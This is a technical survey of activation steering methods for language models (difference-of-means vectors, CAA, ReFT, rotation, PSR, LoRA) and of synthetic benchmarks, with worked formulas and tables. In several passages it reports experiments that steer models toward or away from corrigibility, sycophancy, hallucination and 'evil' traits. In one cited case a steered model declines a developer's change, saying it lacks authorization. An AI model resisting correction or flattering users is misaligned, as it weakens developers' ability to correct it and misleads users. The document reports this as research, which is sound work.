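# Steering language model predictions toward target attribute values: methods and synthetic benchmarks

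## What it means to steer a prediction toward an attribute value

Steering a language model means changing one chosen property of its output while leaving the rest unchanged. Suppose someone asks a chat model why the sky is blue, and it answers in a neutral tone, "Air scatters blue light more than red light, so the sky looks blue." Another reader might want the same answer in a formal tone, such as "The atmosphere scatters blue light more strongly than red light; consequently, the sky appears blue." Both answers make the same claim about light and differ only in tone.

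An attribute is a property of a model's answer that can take different values. Tone, for example, can be "neutral", "casual" or "formal". If steering is meant to make the answer formal, "formal" is the target value. Sentiment is another attribute, as is the country in which a model places a given city.

The user could ask for formality in the prompt. A developer could fine-tune the model by training its weights further on formal answers. Activation steering changes the numbers the model computes while producing an answer, without changing the prompt or the weights.

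### Activations, steering vectors and steering strength

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token it keeps a running vector of numbers, the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. An activation is the vector the model computes at one layer for one token. Llama 2 7B Chat, a 2023 Meta model that many steering papers use, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation. Qwen2.5 7B Instruct has 28 layers and 3,584 numbers, according to Raj (2026) in *How Far Can You Steer?*. After the last layer, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token it could write next. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities.

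A steering vector v has as many numbers as an activation h. Whoever steers the model adds v at a chosen layer while the model runs, so that h becomes

h + λv

where λ is the steering strength. At λ = 0 the model runs as usual, a positive λ pushes toward the target value, and a negative one pushes away from it. The vector usually comes from examples. In the simplest recipe it is the average activation on formal answers minus the average on informal ones.

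The idea predates today's chat models. In *Plug and Play Language Models*, Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019) attached a small attribute classifier, sometimes just a list of topic words, to GPT-2. At every token, they computed which change to the stored activations would raise the classifier's score for the wanted topic or sentiment, then moved the activations a few small steps in that direction. This required a backward pass, a compute-intensive step also used in training, for each output token. In *Activation Addition*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) used no classifier. They ran the model on two short prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", subtracted one set of activations from the other, and added the scaled difference to the activations for a new prompt. The difference from a single pair of prompts is noisy, so in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery,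 Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) averaged the differences over hundreds of contrastive pairs, each with one example that shows the target value and one that doesn't. Many later tests start from this method, known as CAA.

### Three outputs that researchers call a prediction

In the simplest experiments, the prediction is a class label. *Steering Clear* (Krasheninnikov and Krueger, 2024) sets up a toy classification task in which a network assigns several labels to each input. Steering works if the label for the chosen attribute switches to the target value, which can be checked without judgement.

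With language models, the prediction is often the probability of one answer option. Panickssery and colleagues gave Llama 2 Chat questions with two options, (A) and (B), one of which showed the target behaviour. One such behaviour was corrigibility, a readiness to let people change or correct the model. In a typical question, the model reads that its developers want it to use more slang and has to choose whether to consent. On 50 questions not used to build the vector, the 13-billion-parameter model gave the corrigible option an average probability of 0.57 without steering, 0.83 at strength 1 and 0.45 at strength −1.

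People who use a chat model mostly want freely generated text, so testing steering on such text requires deciding whether it has the target attribute, such as formality. Turner and colleagues could test a wedding vector by counting words like "bride" and "honeymoon", but no such word list exists for corrigibility, and one would measure tone only crudely. Researchers usually use a judge model instead, which is a language model that scores another model's outputs. Panickssery and colleagues, for example, had GPT-4 rate answers from 1 to 10. Free text deserves more attention than it has had. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026) observe that researchers have studied steering vectors predominantly on multiple-choice and toy tasks.

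Steering that succeeds on one kind of prediction may fail on another. In *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024) used CAA to steer Llama 2 7B Chat toward corrigibility, then told it that they would like to change its programming so that it speaks more formally. The steered model authorized the change when the question was followed by "yes" and "no" options, but without the options it replied that it could not change its tone without proper authorization. This single prompt shows only that such a gap can occur.

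One cause is that a vector can act on the option letter but hardly at all on what the letter stands for. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, tested this on NormBank, a dataset that marks behaviour in a given setting as taboo, normal or expected. They built their vectors with A for taboo, B for normal and C for expected, froze them, and then reassigned the letters on the test questions. A vector that acts on meaning should then favour whichever letter now stands for the target. Across five reassignments, the push toward the old letters ranged from 3.00 to 4.13 (in log-likelihood, after subtracting the effect of random vectors), while the push toward the right meaning ranged from −0.97 to 2.18. But on Social Chemistry 101, a set of moral judgements about actions, the effect followed the meaning.

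Free answers are also longer than an option letter, which is one token. They may run to hundreds of tokens, each computed from the ones before it, so the effect of steering has more chance to fade or to build up into something odd. Raj steered four models and had a judge model score their free text from 0 to 4. For sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), the average score was 1.35 with negative steering, 2.29 with none and 2.77 with positive steering, as one would hope. For hallucination, steering in either direction raised the average from 1.86 to about 2.08. In a few cases the steered model never finished its answer, which a multiple-choice test would not reveal. Raj used 24 prompts per behaviour and did not check the judge against human ratings, so the exact scores deserve little weight.

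The mismatch also occurs in the opposite direction. When Gao and colleagues reran the published CAA vectors, the sycophancy vector lowered the multiple-choice score but raised sycophancy in free text. Sampled text can also fail to reflect a change in the probabilities. Pres and colleagues steered a model toward short-sighted choices and had it complete a sentence in which a "farsighted individual" picks between a car now and a better car in a year. The model wrote "latter", the patient choice, even though steering had raised the probability of "immediate" to 0.39, equal to that of "latter". Without steering, "immediate" was not among the ten most likely tokens.

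Other evidence suggests that multiple-choice and free-text results agree. Panickssery and colleagues report that adding and subtracting their vectors moved GPT-4's ratings of free text in the intended direction for all seven behaviours they tried. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) compares several ways of building a vector and finds that the difference of means does best on most datasets in free text, as it did in multiple choice. The two formats therefore agree on which method to use, but the free-text vectors came from new pairs without option letters, so the experiment does not show that a vector built from multiple-choice questions also works in free text.

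### The two demands

To pass any test of steering, a method must give the target attribute its target value and leave everything else unchanged. Target efficacy is how strongly the steered output shows the target value. A side effect is any change other than the intended one.

Either demand is easy to meet alone. Steering at strength zero has no side effects because it doesn't change the prediction. At a very high strength, the answer about the sky may be full of words like "heretofore" and no longer be about the sky. Dathathri and colleagues measured whether the text had the wanted topic or sentiment and whether its quality fell as they increased the strength. Panickssery and colleagues used a limited range of strengths because larger ones degraded the text.

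Raj measures the trade-off between steering a behaviour and preserving general performance. For each of 56 combinations of model, behaviour and direction, Raj looked for the steering strength that most increased the target behaviour while keeping the loss on three general benchmarks within a limit. With a limit of one percentage point, the best strength was zero in 32 of the 56 cases. With a limit of five points, it was never zero. Some of the 32 zeros may arise because Raj cautiously rejected any strength for which the data could not rule out a loss above the limit.

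In a toy network, "everything else" means only the other labels. Nobody can list everything else for a language model, so experimenters check a few things and hope they represent the rest. Panickssery and colleagues used MMLU, an exam-style test of knowledge in 57 subjects. Raj tested two things that had not been used to choose the steering strengths, and found that accuracy on school mathematics problems fell by about 10 points on average, though the test used only 64 problems and showed a clear drop in 14 of the 56 cases.

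A knowledge test would also miss side effects on attributes closely related to the target. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (2025) reports that when Llama 3.3 70B was asked to change a text's reading difficulty but not its formality, the formality changed too. Those requests were made in prompts, not with steering vectors. But if the formal examples used to build a vector also contain harder words, there is no reason to expect the vector to separate formality from difficulty. A model steered with it could keep its whole MMLU score while its answers became harder to read.

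### The preference score and its slope

For a question with two answer options, one number expresses how far the model leans toward the target answer:

preference score = logit(target answer) − logit(other answer)

The difference between the logits of the target answer and the other answer is zero when the two are equally likely and positive when the target is more likely. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) prefer this score to the probability that Panickssery and colleagues used, because probabilities flatten out near 0 and 1, while the logit difference should respond more nearly in proportion to a change in the activations. They average the score over a test set at each of seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, fit a straight line to the averages by least squares, and define steerability as the slope of that line.

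Take three strengths, with these mean scores:

| Steering strength | Mean preference score | Probability of the target answer at that score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −1 | −0.5 | 0.38 |
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.71 |

The score rises by 0.7 with each unit of strength, so the slope is 0.7. Because the strengths average zero, the least-squares formula simplifies to ((−1)(−0.5) + (0)(0.2) + (1)(0.9)) / (1 + 0 + 1) = 1.4 / 2 = 0.7, which is the same slope. Each unit of strength about doubles the odds of the target answer, since e to the power 0.7 is 2.01.

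A slope leaves out a good deal. Scores of 4.3, 5.0 and 5.7 have the same slope of 0.7, but there the probability only creeps from 0.987 to 0.997. Scores of −0.5, 0.9 and 0.9 also give 0.7, even though going from strength 0 to strength 1 achieved nothing. And since the scores are averages over questions, a slope of 0.7 can come from one half of the questions with slope 2.0 and another half with slope −0.6, where steering backfires. (Tan and colleagues did find questions of that second kind.)

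Because the score is a difference, it can also rise when the target answer becomes less likely, as long as the other answer's likelihood falls more. Pres and colleagues, who track the two likelihoods separately, saw something like this with full sentences as the answers. Their vector for short-sightedness slightly lowered the likelihood of the short-sighted continuations and lowered that of the far-sighted ones more.

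Slopes from different papers are hard to compare because steering strength has no natural unit. If someone doubles the length of the vector, half the strength has the same effect, so the slope doubles. Raj's remedy is to report the size of the change to the activations relative to their typical size at that layer. The meaning of "steerability" also varies between papers. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* uses it for how closely a model follows a request to change a text, with no steering vector involved.

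### What makes a benchmark synthetic

A benchmark is synthetic when the experimenter has constructed the attributes, the data or the labels, often with the help of a language model. Benchmarks vary a lot in how much is constructed. Krasheninnikov and Krueger constructed the whole task. Tan and colleagues steered ordinary chat models, but most of their questions come from a collection in which a language model wrote 1,000 examples for each of more than 100 categories. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) combines existing question sets with a new dataset about warmth, made with frontier models.

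The first advantage of constructing a dataset is that its attribute values are known. Most text isn't labeled for tone, and tone tends to vary with topic. Contracts, for example, combine formal language with legal subject matter, so a vector derived from them might steer toward legal topics as much as toward formality. *Steering language models in multiple directions*, a post on the forum LessWrong, shows one way to avoid this. GPT-4o wrote the questions under the instruction that each should allow a meaningful answer in several tones, including expert, casual and concise, so that the question alone does not indicate the tone.

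A synthetic benchmark also lets the experimenter set the difficulty. Krasheninnikov and Krueger varied how densely features fill the activation space, how many attributes they steered at once and how many values an attribute could take, which let them see which of these made a method fail. The experimenter can give every method exactly the same examples to learn from, so better training data cannot be the reason one method beats another.

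A drawback of constructed tests is that they can contain unintended regularities. Tan and colleagues randomised which letter stood for the target answer so that their vectors would not encode "A" or "B", but on many datasets steering still worked better toward one letter than the other. A toy network can also be too simple. Krasheninnikov and Krueger note that theirs lacks attributes that vary by degree, such as formality, and superposition, in which an activation stores more features than it has dimensions.

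## How activation steering and fine-tuning change the output

Prompting, steering and fine-tuning can all make a model's answers formal. Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) note in *From Weights to Activations* that prompts and steering are easy to switch off, while full fine-tuning is hard to reverse.

Steering methods range from adding the same vector at every token to using a small extra network to compute the change for each token. More flexible methods can produce changes that simpler ones can't, but they have more parameters, so they can more easily fit chance patterns in the training examples.

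### Adding one fixed vector

Fixed-vector steering adds the same vector v, at strength λ, whatever the input:

h' = h + λv

Adding the steering vector v takes 4,096 additions per steered token in Llama 2 7B, which is negligible compared with the about 7 billion multiplications per token that the model's weights already require. The methods differ in how they obtain v.

A difference-of-means vector is the average activation on examples with the target value minus the average on the other examples. Computing it requires running the model on the examples, but no training. In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) built such vectors for 500 concepts, such as references to the Golden Gate Bridge, using 72 positive and 72 negative examples for each. GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive answers, while the model to be steered wrote the negative ones in response to different instructions. The vectors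 may therefore also contain differences between the two models' prose. Using pairs of examples that differ only in the attribute avoids this problem.

The first principal component of a set of activations is the direction along which they vary most. Wu and colleagues compute it from the positive examples alone, after subtracting their mean. If formal answers vary more in topic than in formality, the component will reflect topic. Its sign is also arbitrary, because v and −v account for the same variation, so someone has to check which one makes the answers more formal.

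A linear probe is a classifier that estimates the probability that an activation comes from a formal answer as sigmoid(w·h), where the sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w until the probabilities match the labels, and w then serves as the steering vector. But the direction that best distinguishes formal from casual answers need not be the direction in which they differ on average. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. Formal and casual answers differ by 1 on average in the first and not at all in the second, and both coordinates have normally distributed noise of the same size with a correlation of 0.8. The difference of means is (1, 0), but the best probe points along (1, −0.8) because subtracting some of the second coordinate cancels noise in the first. Steering with the probe's weights therefore also lowers the second coordinate, even though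 its average is the same for formal and casual answers.

A sparse autoencoder needs no labelled examples. It is a separate network, trained on the activations from a large amount of ordinary text to rewrite each one as a sum of a few entries from a big dictionary of directions:

h ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … , with most of the a's equal to zero

A language model then describes which texts use each entry, and the steering vector is the entry dᵢ whose description fits the target value. The dictionary may have no entry for formality. Wu and colleagues also warn that the descriptions they used tend to focus on single words and miss more abstract properties. They also tried choosing entries by how well each one detected the concept in labelled examples. As with the probe, good detection did not lead to good steering, and these entries steered slightly worse than those picked by description.

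None of these recipes checks what the vector does to the output. Gradient training does. It starts from answers y with the target value and looks for the v that makes them most likely, by minimising

loss(v) = − Σₜ log P(yₜ | question, y before t, with v added to h)

The model's weights stay frozen, but each training step needs a backward pass through the layers above v. The data need no negative examples, but v will encode anything the target answers have in common, including their length or layout, if that makes those answers more likely.

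Earlier work on gradient training trained the steering vector v at strength λ = 1, then searched for a better λ for each finished vector. According to Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, this search takes hundreds of sampled answers per vector. They instead train λ and v together. Each training step changes the product λv through the change in λ, the change in v, and the two combined. For all three contributions to stay at a useful size as the model's width n grows, the product of the two learning rates must stay roughly constant. Bao and colleagues therefore scale the rate for λ with √n and the rate for v with 1/√n. Developers still have to tune the constants that multiply √n and 1/√n, but only once per layer of a model, and can reuse them for every later attribute.

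Wu and colleagues' own method, ReFT-r1, combines a detector with gradient training. It gives each token the score ReLU(w·h), where w is the learned vector, h is the token's activation, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. During training, it multiplies w by the average of the k highest scores in the text and adds the result to every activation. The loss falls as the target answers become more likely and rises with scores outside the top k, so the same w has to detect the attribute and produce it. After training, ReFT-r1 adds a multiple of w to the activations, as with any other fixed vector.

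### One contrastive pair through CAA

CAA, the difference-of-means method of Panickssery and colleagues, requires several choices that its formula does not specify. In their corrigibility question about using more slang, for example, choosing (A) means consenting to the change and choosing (B) means refusing it.

1. Write the question and both options twice, and end one copy with the answer letter A and the other with B. The copy with A is the positive example.
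2. Run the model on both copies and save the activation at the answer letter in every layer.
3. Subtract the activation for B from the activation for A, layer by layer.
4. Do the same for all the other corrigibility questions and average the differences within each layer.
5. Rescale the vector, so that vectors for different behaviours have the same length and a strength of 1 means the same for each.
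6. Choose a layer and a strength, and add λv there to every token that comes after the user's prompt.

Since the copies differ only in their last token, the question's topic and wording largely cancel in step 3, but the answer letter does not. For example, if one coordinate of the activation tracks corrigibility and another tracks the letter, the difference might be (0.9, 2.0) for this question and (0.7, −2.0) for a question where B is the corrigible answer. The average is (0.8, 0), but the letter cancels only because A and B are the corrigible answer equally often. A vector computed from the first pair alone would mostly encode "A".

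To choose the layer, Panickssery and colleagues steered at each one with strengths of −1 and 1. The effect was largest around layer 13 in the 7-billion-parameter model and at layer 14 or 15 in the 13-billion-parameter model. Plots of the smaller model's activations are consistent with this, as the activations for refusing and complying answers overlap at layer 9 and separate at layer 10. A vector taken from layer 13 also works at other layers, sometimes better at earlier ones, but its effect drops steeply around layer 17. They suggest that by then the model has already used the information the vector changes.

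This search has two weaknesses. Activations tend to grow from layer to layer, so a strength of 1 is a relatively smaller push in later layers, and a late layer might have done better with a larger λ. The search also used the same 50 questions per behaviour as the reported results, which makes the effect at the selected layer look somewhat too large. This bias is probably small, because neighbouring layers gave similar effects.

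It also matters which tokens are steered. Panickssery and colleagues suggest that steering fewer tokens of the answer might allow a larger λ before the text degrades. Bao and colleagues steer only a few tokens of the prompt. The model stores intermediate results (keys and values) from the prompt and uses them to process later tokens, so a change to the prompt's activations still affects the answer. This effect could fade in long texts, but Bao and colleagues found it robust on Qwen2.5 32B in contexts of about 1,000 tokens.

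### Setting a level instead of adding a push

A fixed vector pushes a token that is already formal as hard as one that is casual. A projection map corrects for this. Let u be a vector of length 1 that points toward formality, so that u·h measures how formal an activation is, and let c be the level it should have. Then

h' = h + (c − u·h)u

If two tokens are at levels 0.5 and 3 and c = 2, the map moves the first up by 1.5 and the second down by 1, so both end at 2. Adding 1.5u to each would instead put them at 2 and 4.5. With c = 0, the map removes each token's component along u, which researchers call directional ablation. The map requires the same data as a fixed vector and one extra dot product per token at run time.

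This is a simple case of affine steering, h' = Wh + b. In the general form, every number in the new activation can depend on every number in the old one. At width 4,096, W and b together have 16,781,312 entries. A few hundred examples can't determine that many entries without strong assumptions, so practical methods restrict W.

*ReFT* (2024), short for representation fine-tuning, restricts the change to a few directions. Its main version, LoReFT, computes

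h' = h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

where the r rows of R are perpendicular directions of length 1, W has the same shape as R, and b has r numbers. With r = 1, R is just the direction u, W is a single row w, and the formula becomes h' = h + (w·h + b − u·h)u. This is the projection map with w·h + b in place of the constant c. The level can now depend on the rest of the activation, so a question about a contract could receive a more formal answer than a request for a joke.

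Training finds R, W and b with the same loss as for a gradient-trained vector. The developer chooses the layers and the number of tokens to edit at the start and end of the prompt. Because that number is fixed, the computation needed for editing doesn't grow with the length of the prompt or the answer. A simpler version, DiReFT, computes h' = h + W₂ᵀ(W₁h + b) without the perpendicular directions or the subtraction, so it trains faster. It did slightly worse than LoReFT on commonsense questions.

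### Rotating the activation

Adding a vector usually changes the length of an activation as well as its direction. Most layers rescale the activation before using it, so researchers have asked whether steering should change only the direction. *Angular Steering* (2025) proposes a rotation within a plane spanned by two directions, one of them taken from examples of the target behaviour:

h' = (the part of h outside the plane) + (the part of h inside the plane, turned by an angle θ)

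The angle replaces λ. The part outside the plane, which has 4,094 dimensions in a model of width 4,096, is unchanged.

Suppose an activation is (3, 4), with length 5, and its first coordinate measures formality. Adding (2, 0) gives (5, 4), which leaves the second coordinate unchanged. A rotation can also raise the first coordinate to 5, but the result is (5, 0). Because rotation keeps the length fixed, it can increase formality only by shrinking the other coordinate, and a large rotation may remove most of what that coordinate stored.

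*A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) compares six steering methods on seven models and four sets of concepts. It reports that an activation's direction carries most of the information about a concept, which favours steering by rotation. But at high steering strength, methods that strictly preserved the activation's length could make ordinary text much less predictable to the model and damage its abilities. *Selective Steering* (2026) reports that the fast implementation of Angular Steering doesn't preserve length in general, even at an angle of zero, so results from that code are weak evidence about the effect of keeping the length fixed.

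### A gate for each token: Prompt Steering Replacement

In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) try to reproduce a prompt's effect on the model's activations without using the prompt.

Suppose the attribute is sycophancy. Let x be a question in which the user states an opinion, and x' the same question after an instruction to flatter the user. The model writes an answer y' to x'. Heyman and Vandeputte then run the model on that answer twice, once after x' and once after x, and subtract:

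Δᵢ = (activation at token i of y' after x') − (activation at token i of y' after x)

The text of the answer is the same in both runs, so Δᵢ is the change that the instruction caused at that token and layer. This change varies a lot between tokens, so a fixed vector, which adds the same change at every token, cannot exactly reproduce the prompt's effect. In the examples shown, the change is large at sentence boundaries and at points where the answer could turn toward or away from flattery, and small at many other tokens.

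Prompt Steering Replacement (PSR) approximates these changes with a gate, which is a function that sets the strength for each token:

h' = h + λ · ReLU(w·h + b) · z

Here z is the steering vector, and w and b determine how much of it each token receives. If w·h + b is −0.4 at the word "the", the gate is closed and the activation doesn't change. If it is 1.5 at the end of a sentence and λ is 2, the activation moves by 3z. The formula assumes that the prompt's changes lie along one direction in each layer, and that the activation itself contains enough information to determine how large the change should be. An earlier method for steering several attributes at once used the same kind of gate.

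For each trait, Heyman and Vandeputte combined 20 questions with 5 instructions and sampled 10 answers to each combination, 1,000 in all. They discarded answers that a judge model found incoherent or lacking the trait, so PSR is trained only on cases where the prompt worked. Training then adjusts z, w and b to minimise the squared distance between the steered activations and those the prompt produced. For a gate in one layer, the distance also includes the activations in all later layers. During training, λ is the judge's score for how strongly the answer shows the trait, so the gate's role is to determine where to steer. After training, users can set λ freely, as with any steering vector. One version of PSR steers at a single layer and another at all layers.

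A judge rated how strongly the answers showed evil, sycophantic and hallucinating behaviour, and the following scores are averages over the three. Heyman and Vandeputte set λ so that the steered answers were as coherent on average as the prompted ones.

| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Difference of means, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Fixed vector trained to imitate the prompt, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
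| PSR, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Fixed vectors trained to imitate the prompt, all layers | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| PSR, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

At a single layer, the gate raises the score by 9 to 25 points over a fixed vector trained on the same objective. Steering at all layers helps much more, and the gate then makes little difference. It lowers the score by 3 points on one model, raises it by 5 on another and barely changes it on Qwen. With only 20 test questions per trait, such small gaps could be chance. The experiment is therefore clearer evidence for imitating the prompt and steering at every layer than for the gate.

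In measurements of the activations, adding a single fixed vector at one layer leaves that layer's activations further from the prompted ones than no steering does. In later layers, the steered activations come closer to the prompted ones, and their pattern across tokens starts to resemble the prompt's. The later layers apparently turn a change that is the same at every token into one that varies by token.

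PSR does less well with instructions about format, such as answering in JSON. For several of these, training hardly reduced the distance to the prompted activations, which suggests that one direction per layer is too few. Training PSR to make the target answers likely, regardless of the intermediate activations, usually worked better. The best version still followed fewer format instructions than the prompted model on Gemma 2 9B (71.9% against 85.7%), but it did slightly better than prompting on two of the other three models. Some instructions also include a number, such as how many sections to write, which a single vector for "sections" cannot represent.

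*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) includes two even more flexible methods, which use a large auxiliary network. HyperSteer's network produces a steering vector from the model's activations and a plain-language description of the target. FLAS moves the activation along a path that depends on the description. Both need examples of many attributes to train the auxiliary network, but after that a new attribute requires only a description.

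### Fine-tuning the weights

Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss as a gradient-trained vector and may use the same formal answers, but it changes the model's weights, and full fine-tuning changes all of them. The fine-tuned model runs as fast as the original because nothing is added to its activations, but it takes more compute to train and more space to store. Llama 2 7B takes up about 13 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, and a developer needs another copy of that size for each attribute, while a steering vector fits in 8 kilobytes. Because of the compute required, Wu and colleagues fully fine-tuned on only 20 of their 500 concepts. With a small dataset, though, fine-tuning can be quick. Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on 1,000 examples in 10 minutes on two graphics processors, while making a CAA vector took less than 5 minutes on one.

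*LoRA* (2021), which stands for low-rank adaptation, keeps the original weight matrix W frozen and trains a small addition to it:

W' = W + BA

If W turns an input of d_in numbers into an output of d_out numbers, A has r rows and d_in columns, and B has d_out rows and r columns. The rank r is small, often between 1 and 64. Many versions also multiply BA by a fixed constant. The number of trained weights falls from d_in × d_out to r(d_in + d_out), as *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) sets out. For a square matrix in a layer of width 4,096:

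| What is trained | Calculation | Numbers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The whole matrix | 4,096 × 4,096 | 16,777,216 |
| LoRA at rank 1 | 1 × (4,096 + 4,096) | 8,192 |
| A steering vector | 4,096 | 4,096 |

At rank 1, LoRA is closer to steering than the formula suggests. B is then a single column and A a single row, and for an input x

W'x = Wx + B(A·x)

so LoRA adds the fixed vector B to the matrix's output, with a strength A·x that depends on the input. PSR's gate does nearly the same, except that it also has a constant b and can't go below zero. A fixed vector has a counterpart among the weights too. Adding λv to every token after a layer has the same effect as giving the layer's last matrix a constant term of λv.

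In practice LoRA changes many matrices. Rank-1 updates to the four attention matrices in each of the 32 layers of Llama 2 7B contain 1,048,576 numbers in total, 256 times as many as one steering vector. *ReFT* claims that LoReFT needs 15 to 65 times fewer parameters than LoRA. A rank-1 LoReFT edit has 8,193 numbers, one more than a rank-1 LoRA update to one of these matrices, so the saving must come from using fewer edits or a lower rank.

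After training, a developer can compute W + BA once and store it in place of W, so LoRA adds no computation while the model runs. Keeping B and A separate adds some time per token but makes the change easy to switch off.

Supervised fine-tuning only makes formal answers more likely. Preference training compares two answers to the same question, a formal one y₊ and a casual one y₋. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first train a reward model to predict which answer people prefer, then train the language model to produce answers with high predicted reward. Direct preference optimization needs no reward model and minimises

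loss = −log sigmoid( β [ log(P(y₊)/P₀(y₊)) − log(P(y₋)/P₀(y₋)) ] )

where P is the probability under the model in training, P₀ the probability under the original model, and β a constant that sets how closely the two should agree. The loss falls when the formal answer gains more probability than the casual one, relative to where each began. Whatever the two answers share, such as their topic, contributes little, much as it cancels in a contrastive pair. Preference training can change all the weights or only a LoRA update, and a method called RePS applies a preference loss to steering itself.

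### Prompting, and what a strength setting adds

A prompt needs no training, no saved activations and no access to the weights. Someone writes an instruction such as "Answer in a formal tone", or has a language model write a longer one, and places it before the question. The model then has to process the extra tokens with each new request. A steering method that does no better than this has little practical use, which is why benchmarks include a prompt as the baseline. Prompting beat every steering method in Wu and colleagues' original comparison, and Yang and colleagues found that no activation method produced the target better than their main prompt without also causing more side effects.

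A steering vector gives a developer finer control than a prompt. The developer can raise λ from 0 in steps as small as needed and stop before the answers begin to drift off the subject. With a prompt, the developer can ask for "slightly formal" or "very formal" answers, but has to find out by trial what each phrase does, and there may be no wording for a result halfway between them. In the PSR experiments, Heyman and Vandeputte could adjust λ until each steering method reached a coherence of 80 out of 100, and compare the methods at that level. They could not do this for the prompt, because it has no equivalent setting to adjust.

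Choosing a steering strength requires generating many answers. For each concept, Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths on 10 instructions, which produced 140 answers per concept and 70,000 across 500 concepts for each method and layer. They chose the best strength on half of the instructions and reported the score on the other half, so that lucky answers in the first half would not inflate the reported score. One could also weaken a LoRA update by multiplying BA by a number between 0 and 1, although Wu and colleagues tested LoRA without such a setting.

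Steering vectors can also be combined with prompts. Panickssery and colleagues wrote a system prompt for each of their seven behaviours and added the CAA vector at strength 1. On corrigibility, the prompt alone raised the 13-billion-parameter model's average probability of the target answer to 0.79, nearly as far as the vector alone, and the two together raised it to 0.93. Adding the vector to the prompt raised the score for five behaviours and slightly reduced it for the other two, sycophancy and refusal. They acknowledge that a better prompt might have narrowed the gap.

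### The families side by side

The counts below are for a model of width 4,096, at rank 1 where a rank applies.

| Family | What changes | Training data | Numbers to store | Cost while the model runs | Strength setting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompting | The input text | None | Only the prompt | Extra tokens to process | None |
| Fixed vector | h + λv | Examples with and without the target value; target answers alone for gradient training; unlabelled text for a sparse autoencoder | 4,096 | One vector addition per steered token | λ |
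| Projection map | h + (c − u·h)u | As for a fixed vector | 4,097 | One dot product and one addition per steered token | The level c |
| Rotation | Direction of h within a plane | Examples that define the plane | 8,192, plus the angle | A few dot products per steered token | The angle θ |
| LoReFT | h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh) | Target answers | 8,193 per edit | A few dot products at a fixed number of prompt tokens | None in the basic form |
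| PSR | h + λ·ReLU(w·h + b)·z | Questions with and without an instruction, and answers that follow it | 8,193 per layer | One dot product and one addition per steered token and layer | λ |
| LoRA | W + BA | Target answers, or preferred and rejected answers | 8,192 per square matrix | None once merged into W | Possible by scaling BA |
| Full fine-tuning | All weights | Target answers, or preferred and rejected answers | 16,777,216 per square matrix | None | None |

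## Theory: when adding one fixed vector is enough

For some attributes, adding one fixed vector can bring every input to the target value, but for others no fixed vector can, however it is computed. If the model computes its prediction linearly from the activation, we can tell the two cases apart with simple geometry.

### An attribute with three values

Suppose an invented model's activation is a single number x. The attribute is tone, with the values A (casual), B (neutral) and C (formal). Casual inputs have the activation −1, neutral inputs 0 and formal inputs 1. The logits are −x for A, 0.5 for B and x for C, and the model predicts the value with the highest logit. B's logit is higher than A's when x > −0.5 and higher than C's when x < 0.5, so the model predicts B when −0.5 < x < 0.5.

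| Shift added to x | Casual input | Neutral input | Formal input |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −1, predicts A | 0, predicts B | 1, predicts C |
| 1 | 0, predicts B | 1, predicts C | 2, predicts C |
| −1 | −2, predicts A | −1, predicts A | 0, predicts B |
| −2 | −3, predicts A | −2, predicts A | −1, predicts A |

A shift of −2 makes all three inputs casual, but no shift sends more than one of them to B. The inputs are at least 1 apart, and adding the same number to each doesn't change the distances between them. The interval for B is 1 wide and excludes its endpoints, so it can't contain two of the shifted inputs.

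The difference of means fails even earlier. The mean activation is 0 both on neutral inputs and on an equal mix of casual and formal inputs, so the steering vector is zero and has no effect at any strength. With three casual inputs for every formal one, the vector would be 0.5. At strength 2, it would make the casual inputs neutral and the neutral ones formal.

Affine steering, by contrast, can make the model predict B for all three inputs. One map that does this sends every x to 0 (W = 0 and b = 0). Another is x' = 0.4x, which moves the inputs to −0.4, 0 and 0.4 and keeps them distinguishable.

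The fixed vector fails because B sits between A and C on a line. Suppose the activation had a second coordinate y, equal to zero on all three inputs, and B's logit were 0.5 + y. Adding 1 to y would raise B's logit to 1.5, while the other two never exceed 1, so one vector would work for every input. The difference of means would still be zero, because the examples don't differ in y. Gradient training could find the vector because its loss depends on the output, so a zero difference of means doesn't prove that fixed-vector steering is impossible.

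### The condition for a linear readout

In general, let the logit of value k be w_k·h + b_k, where w_k holds the readout weights for that value and b_k is a constant called the bias. After someone adds λv, the lead of the target t over a rival k is

(w_t − w_k)·h + b_t − b_k + λ(w_t − w_k)·v

Only the first term depends on the input. If no activation is longer than R, that term is never below −R|w_t − w_k|. So if some v makes (w_t − w_k)·v positive for every rival, the target wins on every input once

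λ > ( R|w_t − w_k| + b_k − b_t ) / ( (w_t − w_k)·v ) for every rival k

For target A in the example, with v = −1 and R = 1, the bound is 1.5 against B and 1 against C, so any strength above 1.5 works.

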